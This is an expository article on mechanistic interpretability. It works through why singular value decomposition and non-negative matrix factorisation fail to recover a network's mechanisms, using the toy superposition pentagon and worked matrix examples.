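# Why singular value decomposition and non-negative matrix factorisation cannot recover a network's mechanisms when there are more of them than the matrix rank

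## What does it mean to split a weight matrix into mechanisms?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the wanted ones. Even when the network works well, training doesn't explain how the parameters produce those outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by working out which parts of a network do which jobs.

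Most of a network's parameters are in tables called weight matrices, so one natural step is to split a weight matrix into simpler pieces that add up to it. Interpretability researchers have used two standard mathematical tools for this. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) writes a matrix with no negative entries as a product of two other matrices with no negative entries. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that neither tool can recover the mechanisms, even in principle, when the number of separate jobs a matrix does exceeds its rank.

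### Matrices, activations and rank

A network layer multiplies its input vector, which is a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. If W has m1 rows and m2 columns, m2 numbers go in and m1 come out. The vectors that pass through the network are called activations. The hidden dimension is the number of coordinates in a layer's output, here m1.

Multiplying an input vector by W gives a sum of W's columns, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of the input. If only the third entry is nonzero, only the third column affects the output.

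Networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between matrix multiplications, because a chain of multiplications alone would be equivalent to a single one. Here the function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It is at most min(m1, m2), the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. The simplest non-zero matrices have rank one, and each is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Such a matrix measures how much of the row's direction an input contains and outputs that amount of the column's direction, which is usually shortened to saying that it reads one direction and writes one direction.

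Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. The same matrix can also be written as a longer sum, with no upper limit on the number of terms.

### What researchers mean by a mechanism

A mechanism is a part of the network's parameters that does one job and matters only on inputs that need that job. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters that store this fact may be spread across several layers. Changing them changes the output on inputs where the fact matters, but on any other input one could set them to zero without changing the output. Removing or shrinking a part to see whether the output changes is called ablation.

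Splitting a weight matrix into mechanisms assumes that not every input uses the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* because a network without such modularity would have no separable parts to find.

Braun and colleagues split a network's weights into a sum of components and ask for three properties. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights; minimal, meaning that a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input; and simple, meaning that each involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means few matrices and low rank. These criteria are inspired by the minimum description length principle that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues think it fair to call the components the network's mechanisms to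 the extent that they have all three properties.

No single property is enough to identify the mechanisms. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly faithful, but it is needlessly long and its units mix unrelated jobs. Treating the entire set of weights as one component is also faithful and keeps the number of components to one, but that component is as complicated as the network itself. The properties can also conflict. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, choose how much each property counts and minimise the total penalty, so the mechanisms they find depend partly on that choice.

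A decomposition can sum exactly to the original weights and need only one component on each input, yet teach us nothing about the original network. One can build such a decomposition from specialist networks, each good at one task that the original can do but unrelated to how the original works inside, plus a last component equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. Braun and colleagues rule this out with a stricter test, which requires that the output stay the same when the unused components are removed wholly or partly, in any combination. The specialist decomposition fails because removing only some of the unused components leaves a meaningless mixture of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues now list this requirement as a fourth property, mechanistic faithfulness, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) sets out much the same four requirements.

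The criterion still assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt that this holds in general. Suppose a network must double each of two features but has only one dimension to hold both. It can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number, so that a single weight of 2 doubles either. If each doubling were a separate mechanism with its own weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4, which is wrong. One could reply that the shared weight is one mechanism, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural where features only partly share weights. Braun and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the assumption holds for networks of realistic size.

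It is also unsettled whether such networks have mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues say in a footnote that one would first have to accept philosophically that they do, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations among the field's unsolved problems. The argument about SVD and NMF therefore starts from a toy model small enough for a person to work out what its mechanisms should be.

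### A network that stores five features in two dimensions

The toy model comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature, for their purposes, is a property of the input that a network might represent, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph. The model's input x is a list of m2 numbers, one for each feature, which give the strength of that feature. The network squeezes this list into a hidden vector of only m1 numbers, with m1 smaller than m2, and then tries to recover the original list:

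```
output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)
```

W compresses the input, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, recovers it. The bias b is a list of constants that the network adds before the ReLU. Column c of W is the direction in hidden space that represents feature c.

With m1 dimensions, up to m1 features can have directions at right angles to each other, so they don't disturb one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes of the same model. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. Mathematicians call such a set of directions overcomplete. Researchers are still studying when this is possible, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) focuses on when a W and a b of this shape can represent well every sparse input, meaning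 one in which most of the numbers are zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained the model with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

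A simplified pentagon is easy to check by hand. Let every column of W have length 1, and put the columns at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees:

```
      w₁      w₂      w₃      w₄      w₅
    [ 1.000   0.309  −0.809  −0.809   0.309 ]
W = [ 0.000   0.951   0.588  −0.588  −0.951 ]
```

This matrix has rank two because its first two columns are independent and the other three are weighted sums of them. For instance, w₃ = 0.618 w₂ − w₁.

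When only feature 1 is on, x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the hidden vector is w₁. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of w₁ with each of the five columns. Because the columns all have length 1, each dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the output is (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). Feature 1 comes back at its full value, but its two neighbours also show 0.309, although neither is on. Elhage and colleagues call this unwanted overlap interference.

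The bias and the ReLU remove this interference. Adding a bias of −0.309 to every output gives (0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the correct feature stays active, though its value is too low. Negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero, and the negative bias brings small positive interference down to zero. Without the ReLU, all interference would count as error, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

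A network that learns the pentagon uses slightly different values from the hand-made version. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, proved that a regular pentagon is a critical point of the model, a place where the training error is locally flat, when inputs contain one active feature at a time. Their columns have length 1.170 and their bias is −0.282, so feature 1 comes back as 1.088 instead of the hand-made version's 0.691, and each neighbour keeps a residue of 0.141. Some interference gets through, but the average squared error is only about a fifth of the hand-made version's.

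### Why the inputs have to be sparse

The pentagon works when only one feature is on. When several are on, the results depend on which ones. The table below gives the hand-made network's results for features at full strength.

| Active features | Before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) | (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.309, 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809) | (0, 0.691, 0, 0, 0) |
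| 1 and 2 | (1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0) |
| all five | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Neighbouring features reinforce each other, so when features 1 and 2 are on, the network recovers both perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are on, the network recovers neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is off. When all five are on, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

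A better recovery step could not fix the error when features 1 and 3 occur together. The sum w₁ + w₃ equals 0.618 times w₂, so an input with features 1 and 3 at full strength produces the same two-number hidden vector as an input with feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. The network must therefore give both inputs the same output, and an output that reconstructs feature 2 alone is more often right if features rarely occur together.

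How well this arrangement works depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the five features is absent 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then 59 per cent of inputs are empty, 33 per cent have exactly one active feature, and 8 per cent have two or more. Only that last 8 per cent can cause this kind of problem, and half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which are harmless. If the features are always present, the problem occurs on every input, and it is better to drop three features and store the other two cleanly.

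### The five mechanisms of the toy model

The toy model's task is to copy each of five features from input to output, so one can see the model as five small copying circuits squeezed into one matrix. Olah and colleagues propose this reading alongside the usual one about features. If this reading is right, there should be one mechanism for each feature.

Braun and colleagues propose the following candidates. Let Z(c) be a matrix of the same shape as W that keeps column c and has zeros everywhere else. In symbols,

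```
Z(c) = w_c e_cᵀ
```

where w_c is column c of W and e_cᵀ is a row vector with a 1 in place c and zeros in the other places. For the pentagon, the second of these matrices is

```
       [ 0   0.309   0   0   0 ]
Z(2) = [ 0   0.951   0   0   0 ]
```

These five matrices are faithful because they sum to W. They are also simple, because each is one column vector times one row vector and so has rank one. Z(c) reads feature c from the input and writes the direction w_c into hidden space.

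To check minimality, we replace W with Z(1) on both sides of the model, keep the bias, and switch on feature 1. The only non-zero entry of Z(1)ᵀZ(1) is a 1 in the top left corner, so the values before the bias are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The bias and the ReLU turn them into (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same output as with the full W. The full W also produces interference terms, but the ReLU sets them to zero.

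The candidates also pass the stricter test. If Z(1) is kept whole and the other four are shrunk independently by any amounts, the interference on each neighbour is some fraction of 0.309, which the bias still cancels. The interference on the two remaining features is still negative or zero, so the output does not change. If Z(1) is removed instead, the output for feature 1 drops to zero.

This exactness holds only for the hand-made numbers and inputs with one active feature. In the trained pentagon of Chen and colleagues, the full matrix gives 0.141 on each neighbour, whereas Z(1) alone gives zero there. Braun and colleagues accordingly write that the outputs would be "almost identical". When features 1 and 3 are both on, even the hand-made version shows a gap. The full matrix gives 0.309 for feature 2, while Z(1) and Z(3) alone give zero, so reproducing the network's mistake also requires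 Z(2). The case for treating the five matrices as separate mechanisms therefore depends on sparse inputs, as does the pentagon itself.

Braun and colleagues call the matrices "reasonable candidates" for the ground-truth mechanisms, meaning the correct decomposition that one can infer from how the model works. They add that, strictly, mechanism c should also include entry c of the bias, which they leave out for convenience. There are other ways to write W as a sum, but Z(1) to Z(5) meet the three demands of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity well, so we can judge a method's output against them.

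### The claim about SVD and NMF

The pentagon has five mechanisms and a matrix of rank two. Braun and colleagues also studied a larger version with 40 features and a hidden dimension of 10, which has 40 mechanisms and a rank of at most 10.

They report that their own method recovered components close to the Z(c). They write that SVD and NMF can find at most rank(W) = min(m1, m2) components, and therefore "could not decompose W into its ground truth mechanisms even in principle". For the pentagon, SVD and NMF can find at most two of the five components needed.

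Braun and colleagues offer no proof in the main text beyond this count. They treat the limit on the number of components as known for both SVD and NMF, and compare it with the number of mechanisms. The equals sign is also imprecise, since the rank of a matrix can be lower than min(m1, m2); the two are equal for the pentagon because its matrix has full rank. Later in the paper, they object instead that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition and works on one layer at a time, and that the factorisations in earlier work, even where they are faithful, do not yield minimal and simple components. This objection concerns the kind of component these tools produce, and it could hold even if they produced more of them.

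Any limit of two must come from the rules by which each tool chooses its terms, because the matrix itself allows more. W has rank two, but it is the sum of five rank-one matrices, Z(1) to Z(5). Although the columns of these matrices all lie in a two-dimensional hidden space, W has ten entries, and the five matrices are linearly independent when each is treated as a list of ten numbers. The parameter space therefore has room for all five.

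## Why can singular value decomposition return no more components than the rank?

For SVD, the limit comes from the rule that its terms must be at right angles to one another. SVD writes a weight matrix as

```
W = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + s_k u_k v_kᵀ
```

Each term is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by s, and outputs the result along the direction u. The u's are the left singular vectors and the v's are the right singular vectors. They all have length 1, the u's are at right angles to each other, and the v's are at right angles to each other. The numbers s are the singular values, which are positive and listed from largest to smallest. Every non-zero matrix has such a decomposition.

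### The proof

The u's are vectors with m1 coordinates. Suppose some weighted sum of them, a₁u₁ + … + a_k u_k, equals zero. The dot product of this sum with u₁ is a₁, because u₁ has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so a₁ must be zero. The same goes for every other weight. The u's are therefore linearly independent, and a space of m1 dimensions holds at most m1 linearly independent vectors, so k is at most m1. The same argument applied to the v's shows that k is at most m2.

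The number of terms is exactly the rank. Every output of W is a weighted sum of the u's, and every u is, up to scale, an output, since W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ for each i. The outputs therefore fill the k-dimensional space that the u's span, and the dimension of that space is the rank. *Singular Value Decomposition and Neural Networks* (2019) gives this equality as a standard property of SVD. So the claim by Braun and colleagues holds for SVD.

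The pentagon's five mechanisms satisfy the rule for read directions but not for write directions. Their read directions are the five input features, which are at right angles to one another. Their write directions all lie in a plane, where at most two directions can be at right angles.

### What SVD does to the pentagon

The quickest way to the pentagon's singular values is the two-by-two matrix W Wᵀ. If we substitute the SVD into this product, the v's drop out and leave s₁² u₁u₁ᵀ + s₂² u₂u₂ᵀ. The u's are therefore directions that W Wᵀ stretches without turning, and the stretch factors are the squared singular values. The entries of W Wᵀ are the dot products of W's rows:

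```
row 1 · row 1 = 1 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 + 0.095 = 2.5
row 2 · row 2 = 0 + 0.905 + 0.345 + 0.345 + 0.905 = 2.5
row 1 · row 2 = 0 + 0.294 − 0.476 + 0.476 − 0.294 = 0
```

So W Wᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix, which stretches every direction by the same factor. Both singular values of W are √2.5 = 1.581, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as u₁ and u₂.

The simplest choice is the two axes of the hidden space. The right singular vectors are then the rows of W divided by 1.581, and the two components are

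```
             [ 1.000   0.309  −0.809  −0.809   0.309 ]
horizontal = [ 0       0       0       0       0     ]

             [ 0       0       0       0       0     ]
vertical   = [ 0.000   0.951   0.588  −0.588  −0.951 ]
```

SVD has split the matrix into its rows, but the mechanisms are its columns. To see what each component does, we can substitute it for W on both sides of the model and keep the bias of −0.309. The table gives the outputs when one feature is on at full strength.

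| Active feature | Full W | Horizontal only | Vertical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.691, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.595, 0.250, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.691, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.345, 0.345, 0) | (0, 0.250, 0.036, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0.691, 0) | (0, 0, 0.345, 0.345, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.036, 0.250) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.691) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.250, 0.595) |

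Feature 1 happens to lie on the horizontal axis, so the horizontal component alone reproduces its output. With only the vertical component, that output falls from 0.691 to 0. Neither component alone reproduces the output of any other feature. With only the horizontal component, features 2 and 5 disappear from the output and features 3 and 4 become indistinguishable. With only the vertical component, feature 3 as input produces mostly feature 2 as output.

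Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a single component reproduces a feature's output exactly only if its u points along that feature's direction. No two directions of the pentagon are at right angles, as the axes must be, so at most one feature can line up with an axis. Reproducing the other four features' outputs takes both components, which together make up the whole matrix. The decomposition is faithful and each component has rank one, but it is not minimal.

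The two singular values are equal because the pentagon is regular. The trained pentagon of Chen and colleagues is also regular, with longer columns, and both its singular values are 1.850. If training leaves a network slightly irregular, the singular values are not exactly equal, but the irregularity then determines the axes. If the column for feature 2 in the hand-made matrix is one per cent longer than the rest, the singular values become 1.587 and 1.581, and u₁ points along feature 2. If the column for feature 1 is the longer one instead, u₁ points along feature 1, which is 72 degrees away, even though the five mechanisms are almost the same in both cases.

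### Two mechanisms in two dimensions

Having too many mechanisms is only one way for SVD to fail. The following matrix has two columns, two mechanisms and rank two, so the limit on the number of components does no harm:

```
W = [ 1   0.8 ]
    [ 0   0.6 ]
```

Both columns have length 1, and the angle between them is 37 degrees. If each column is a mechanism, as in the pentagon, the right answer is to split the matrix into its columns. SVD returns singular values of 1.342 and 0.447, with right singular vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two components are

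```
[ 0.9   0.9 ]         [  0.1   −0.1 ]
[ 0.3   0.3 ]   and   [ −0.3    0.3 ]
```

The larger component depends on the sum of the two features, so its output is the same for either. The smaller one depends on their difference. With a bias of −0.8 to cancel the interference, the full matrix outputs (0.2, 0) for feature 1 and (0, 0.2) for feature 2. The larger component alone outputs (0.1, 0.1) for both, and the smaller one alone outputs (0, 0) for both.

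The two features stay equally mixed as the two columns approach a right angle. For any two columns of length 1 with a nonzero dot product c, even 0.01, the right singular vectors are the same equal mixtures of the two features, and the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At c = 0 the singular values are equal, and the mixture becomes arbitrary.

A difference in length between the columns pulls the right singular vectors towards the individual features. If one column is twice as long as the other and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the singular vectors lie within 4 degrees of the individual features. With a cosine of 0.8, they are 23 degrees off. The singular vectors get closer to the features as the columns' inner product gets smaller relative to the difference between their squared lengths.

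SVD must return the mechanisms themselves if each one reads one direction and writes one direction, all the read directions are at right angles to one another, all the write directions are too, and no two mechanisms have the same strength. The sum of the mechanisms is then already an SVD of W, and a matrix whose singular values all differ has only one SVD, apart from flipping the signs of a u and its v together, which leaves the term unchanged. If two mechanisms have equal strength, SVD may return any rotation of the pair instead.

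Counting free numbers makes this uniqueness plausible. *Singular Value Decomposition and Neural Networks* counts (m1 + m2 + 1)r numbers in an SVD with r terms, and r² + r constraints on them, because the singular vectors must have unit length and those on each side must be at right angles to each other. For a two-by-five matrix of rank two, that is 16 numbers and 6 constraints, which leaves 10 free numbers, the same as the number of entries in the matrix. Without the right-angle constraints, there would be more free numbers than entries, and many other sums of rank-one matrices would fit equally well.

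### Singular vectors in trained networks

This argument does not establish whether trained weights come close to those conditions. Researchers were already applying SVD to weights before the objection appeared. Braun and colleagues cite Millidge and Black (2022) and Meller and Berkouk's *Singular Value Representation* (2023).

Meller and Berkouk treated each singular value, with its u and v, as a unit of the network and called it a spectral neuron. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 neurons and 10 outputs. Its four weight matrices gave 40, 40, 40 and 10 spectral neurons, the most that matrices of these sizes can have. They measured the link between spectral neurons in consecutive layers as the squared dot product of one's output direction and the other's input direction. After training, the strong links were mainly between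 spectral neurons with large singular values. Removing the weakly linked ones changed test accuracy by only about one percentage point.

This result concerns the space that the remaining singular vectors span, not the individual vectors. Removing the weak units leaves a lower-rank matrix in each layer, and the network's accuracy is the same however one writes that matrix as a sum. The experiment is good evidence that the digit network needs few dimensions, but it doesn't show whether each spectral neuron does a job of its own.

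We also cannot safely assume that small singular values are generally noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weights of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with what one would expect of random matrices. The weights differed from the random pattern at both the smallest and the largest singular values. The singular vectors at both ends overlapped considerably with the directions along which the activations vary, which suggests that they reflect something learned in training.

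More recently, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for jobs inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much information each word's position takes from the others. In *Beyond Components*, they applied SVD to the matrices of attention heads and of the ordinary layers between them. They gave every singular direction a mask, a number from 0 to 1 that scales it, and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible.

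One of Ahmad and colleagues' tasks was indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. They found that a sparse set of directions was enough to stay close to the model's original predictions. They also report that heads with a single known role, such as copying the right name to the output, contain several subfunctions along different singular directions. On a task about pronouns, scaling certain directions moved the prediction towards "he" or "she". They say some directions remain hard to interpret.

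A mask of this kind can only choose among the directions that SVD produces. If a few of them are enough, the task needs only a small part of the matrix, but another set of directions might have worked as well or better. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* has a similar problem. It splits the layers between attention heads into orthogonal rank-one parts and finds them interpretable, but SVD makes the parts orthogonal whether or not the network's mechanisms are.

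### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, took up the question of why singular vectors should match anything in the network. They studied the matrix Ω with which a head scores a pair of words. If x and y are the activation vectors at the two words, the score is

```
xᵀ Ω y = s₁ (x·u₁)(v₁·y) + s₂ (x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …
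```

Each term is large only when x contains the direction u and y contains the matching direction v. A mechanism of the head is therefore a pair of features that raises the score when both are present. The rank of Ω is at most the head dimension, which is usually much smaller than the dimension of x.

They added such a head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained it to respond to one pair of features. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, they trained the head to respond to 20 pairs, and each pair matched a pair of singular vectors.

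SVD works on these models even though their features are in superposition, as in the pentagon, because the matrix itself has to hold no more mechanisms than its rank. During training, the features that mattered to the head became orthogonal to the rest, which made the inputs easier to reconstruct. The distinct strengths, however, were designed in, as Franco and colleagues set a different target score for each of the 20 pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case where several mechanisms are equally strong and SVD has no basis for choosing.

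They also prove a theorem for a head with one pair of interest. In the formal version, they assume that the target scores come from a rank-one matrix built from the two features, with a correction for their correlations with other features. They then show that this matrix is the only minimum of the training loss. If the features spread evenly in all directions, as the pentagon's do, the correction changes only the matrix's scale, and the singular vectors point exactly along the features. Since the target already has the form of a single mechanism, the theorem doesn't establish how a head would divide its matrix among several.

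A second theorem bounds the error when the features are spread unevenly. It defines e and f as the largest deviations from an even spread on each side, and τ as 4ef + 2e + 2f. If e and f are below 1/2 and τ is below 1, the sine of the angle between singular vector and feature is less than τ/(1 − τ). With both deviations at 0.05, τ is 0.21 and the angle is at most about 15 degrees.

Real models seem to lie far outside this range. Franco and colleagues estimated the deviation in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and got values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. When they imposed deviations of this size on the toy model, the mean cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they call good alignment. This is better than chance, since a random direction in the toy model's ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten orthogonal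 axes. But it is well short of recovery, since a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features in a pair of words matter to the head, then only a few terms of the sum above should be large. They checked this on the name task with GPT-2 and with Pythia-160M, a small language model with published copies from many stages of training. In Pythia the sums became sparser during training, and typically one to four terms were enough to account for the attention.

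That last count somewhat overstates the sparsity, because it is the fewest terms whose sum reaches or exceeds the total. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so one large positive term may reach the total even when several others matter. The stronger evidence comes from a control in which they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values. The sparsity disappeared, so it depends on the directions of the vectors. The largest terms also often came from the smallest singular values, which a simple low-rank explanation would not predict. Not all heads were this sparse, and sparse sums can't show that each singular vector is one feature. Still, this is the best evidence in the work described here that singular vectors in real attention heads are more than a mathematical convenience.

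### How interpretable singular vectors fit with the limit

These findings are consistent with the proof, which limits how many components SVD can return but doesn't limit how interpretable they are. All 64 singular components of a rank-64 matrix could be interpretable even if the matrix implements a hundred mechanisms.

Franco and colleagues examined a small case of this kind in a study they describe as preliminary. They gave a five-dimensional head between five and ten pairs of features to respond to, again with steadily declining target scores. The pairs with the highest targets mostly kept their own singular vectors, while those with the lowest shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, so it could match a feature from one with a feature from another. Someone who inspected only the leading singular vectors would see mostly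 one pair in each, and might conclude that the method had worked without noticing the mechanisms combined in the last component.

A singular vector can also be easy to interpret because it blends related mechanisms. Suppose the two columns in the two-by-two example stood for cats and dogs. The larger component responds to the sum of the cat and dog inputs, and its u lies midway between the two columns, 18 degrees from each. A researcher would reasonably label it "pets". The label would correctly describe when the component responds, but the matrix would have separate mechanisms for cats and dogs and none for pets.

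A few terms may account for a head's attention on any one prompt, while different prompts use different directions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco (2026) traces the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a word, one prompt at a time. On the name task, prompts with different structures fell into distinct clusters, and the same heads received systematically different signals from one cluster to another. In a version with four languages, the model reused its heads across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Counting singular vectors prompt by prompt can't show whether a matrix has few mechanisms or many that rarely act together, because we would expect sparse use on each prompt in both cases.

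### One matrix at a time

Regardless of rank, SVD is also limited because it decomposes one matrix at a time, whereas a mechanism may involve several. Braun and colleagues built a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers, and computing a function can use neurons in both layers. Applying SVD to each matrix would give separate lists of components, without showing which components in one list belong with which in another.

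Putting all the matrices into one large matrix doesn't solve this. If they sit as blocks along the diagonal with zeros elsewhere, the SVD of the large matrix is the SVDs of the blocks put together. Multiplying matrices combines them, and Franco and colleagues do this for attention, since Ω is the product of two weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. When a ReLU or similar function comes between two matrices, their product no longer describes what the network computes. Meller and Berkouk's links between layers leave out the nonlinear function, as they acknowledge, so a strong link shows that two directions line up, but not whether a signal gets from one to the other.

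## Does the same limit hold for non-negative matrix factorisation?

NMF has no right-angle rule, so the proof for SVD doesn't carry over to it. Its two factors, A and B, only have to be free of negative entries, like W itself:

```
W ≈ A B = a₁ b₁ᵀ + a₂ b₂ᵀ + … + a_k b_kᵀ
```

A has m1 rows and k columns, and B has k rows and m2 columns. Their product is a sum of k rank-one components, each a column of A times the matching row of B. The user chooses k, and an algorithm searches for the A and B whose product is closest to W. Guo and Holy (2024), in *An optimal pairwise merge algorithm improves the quality and consistency*, measure closeness by the sum of squared differences between entries, one of the most common choices.

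The appeal of NMF is that its components can only add. Take this matrix:

```
    [ 1  1  0  0 ]
W = [ 1  0  1  0 ]
    [ 0  1  0  1 ]
    [ 0  0  1  1 ]
```

The largest SVD component of W is 0.5 in all sixteen places, including the eight where W is zero. The other components have to cancel those eight values with negative entries, so one can't interpret the first component on its own. In an exact NMF, no component can be positive where W is zero, because the others have no negative entries to cancel it. Donoho and Stodden (2003) recount in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that Lee and Seung proposed NMF for collections of images and claimed that it would find the parts of the pictured object.

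### Rank and non-negative rank

The non-negative rank of a matrix is the smallest k for which an exact NMF exists. Andersons, Sawall and colleagues (2024), in *On hidden rank deficiency in MCR problems*, use it to analyse chemical spectra and note that it is never below the ordinary rank, which is the number of rank-one terms needed when negative entries are allowed. Nor is it ever above min(m1, m2), because two exact factorisations are always available. If I is the identity matrix, W = I W splits W into its m1 rows, and W = W I splits it into its m2 columns. So

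```
rank(W) ≤ non-negative rank(W) ≤ min(m1, m2)
```

The 4 by 4 matrix above shows that the first two numbers can differ. Its first and fourth rows add up to the same vector as its second and third, so the fourth row equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1. The first three rows are independent, which makes the rank 3. The minus sign in that formula is what NMF forbids, and an exact NMF needs four components. To prove this, mark four of the positive entries:

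```
[ 1*  1   0   0  ]
[ 1   0   1*  0  ]
[ 0   1*  0   1  ]
[ 0   0   1   1* ]
```

Suppose one component a bᵀ were positive at the first two marks, (1, 1) and (2, 3), with the row given first. Then the first entry of a and the third entry of b would both be positive, so the component would also be positive at (1, 3). But W is zero there, and no other component can be negative to compensate. The zeros at (3, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 2) rule out the other five pairs of marks in the same way. Each mark therefore needs its own component, and four components are enough because W = I W.

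The same matrix can serve as W in the toy model. With a bias of −1, feature 1 alone gives (2, 1, 1, 0) before the bias and (1, 0, 0, 0) at the output, and the model also recovers the other three features exactly. The four columns are therefore four mechanisms, by the same reasoning as for the pentagon. SVD can return only three components, but NMF with k = 4 can return all four mechanisms, so the limit of "at most rank(W)" is wrong for NMF.

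NMF may still not return the mechanisms. Any two rows of W have a 1 in the same position at most once, so a single component can cover at most two of the eight 1s, either both 1s in a row or both 1s in a column. Four components must therefore cover all eight without overlap, so they must be either the four rows or the four columns. Both factorisations reproduce W exactly, but only the columns are mechanisms. If we keep only the first row, feature 1 gives (1, 1, 0, 0) before the bias and zero at the output.

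### More components than rows or columns

The upper bound min(m1, m2) limits how many components an exact fit needs. It doesn't limit how many a user may ask for, and nothing in the definition of NMF stops k from being larger. A smaller matrix shows what happens then:

```
W = [ 1   0.707   0 ]
    [ 0   0.707   1 ]
```

With a bias of −0.707, the toy model recovers each of these three features at a strength of 0.293 when only that feature is on. The three mechanisms share two dimensions, and the matrix has no negative entries. Because its first and third columns lie along the two axes, the only exact NMF for k = 2 splits the matrix into its two rows. This factorisation has zero error but does not recover the three mechanisms.

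For k = 3, splitting W into its columns is an allowed and exact answer. This contradicts the claim that NMF could not find the mechanisms even in principle. However, the following product also equals W for every s between 0 and 1:

```
[ 1   0.707   0 ]   [ 1   0.707s   0 ]
[ 0   0.707   1 ] × [ 0   1 − s    0 ]
                    [ 0   0.707s   1 ]
```

At s = 0 the components are the three mechanisms. At s = 1 the middle component vanishes, and the other two are the rows again. The reconstruction error is zero for every s from 0 to 1, so it can't be used to single out s = 0. Other factorisations have the same kind of non-uniqueness, and the next section gives the general argument.

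People who use NMF often don't know the right k in advance. Guo and Holy note that too few components miss or merge features, while too many may split one feature into several or fit noise. They start with too many, repeatedly merge the pair whose merger worsens the fit least, and look for the point where the loss of fit changes sharply. On two of four previously studied datasets, this gave the same number of components that earlier researchers had chosen (3 for a recording of "Mary had a little lamb" and 13 for a Bach prelude and fugue). The method still relies on the fit, though, and in the three-feature example two components already fit perfectly.

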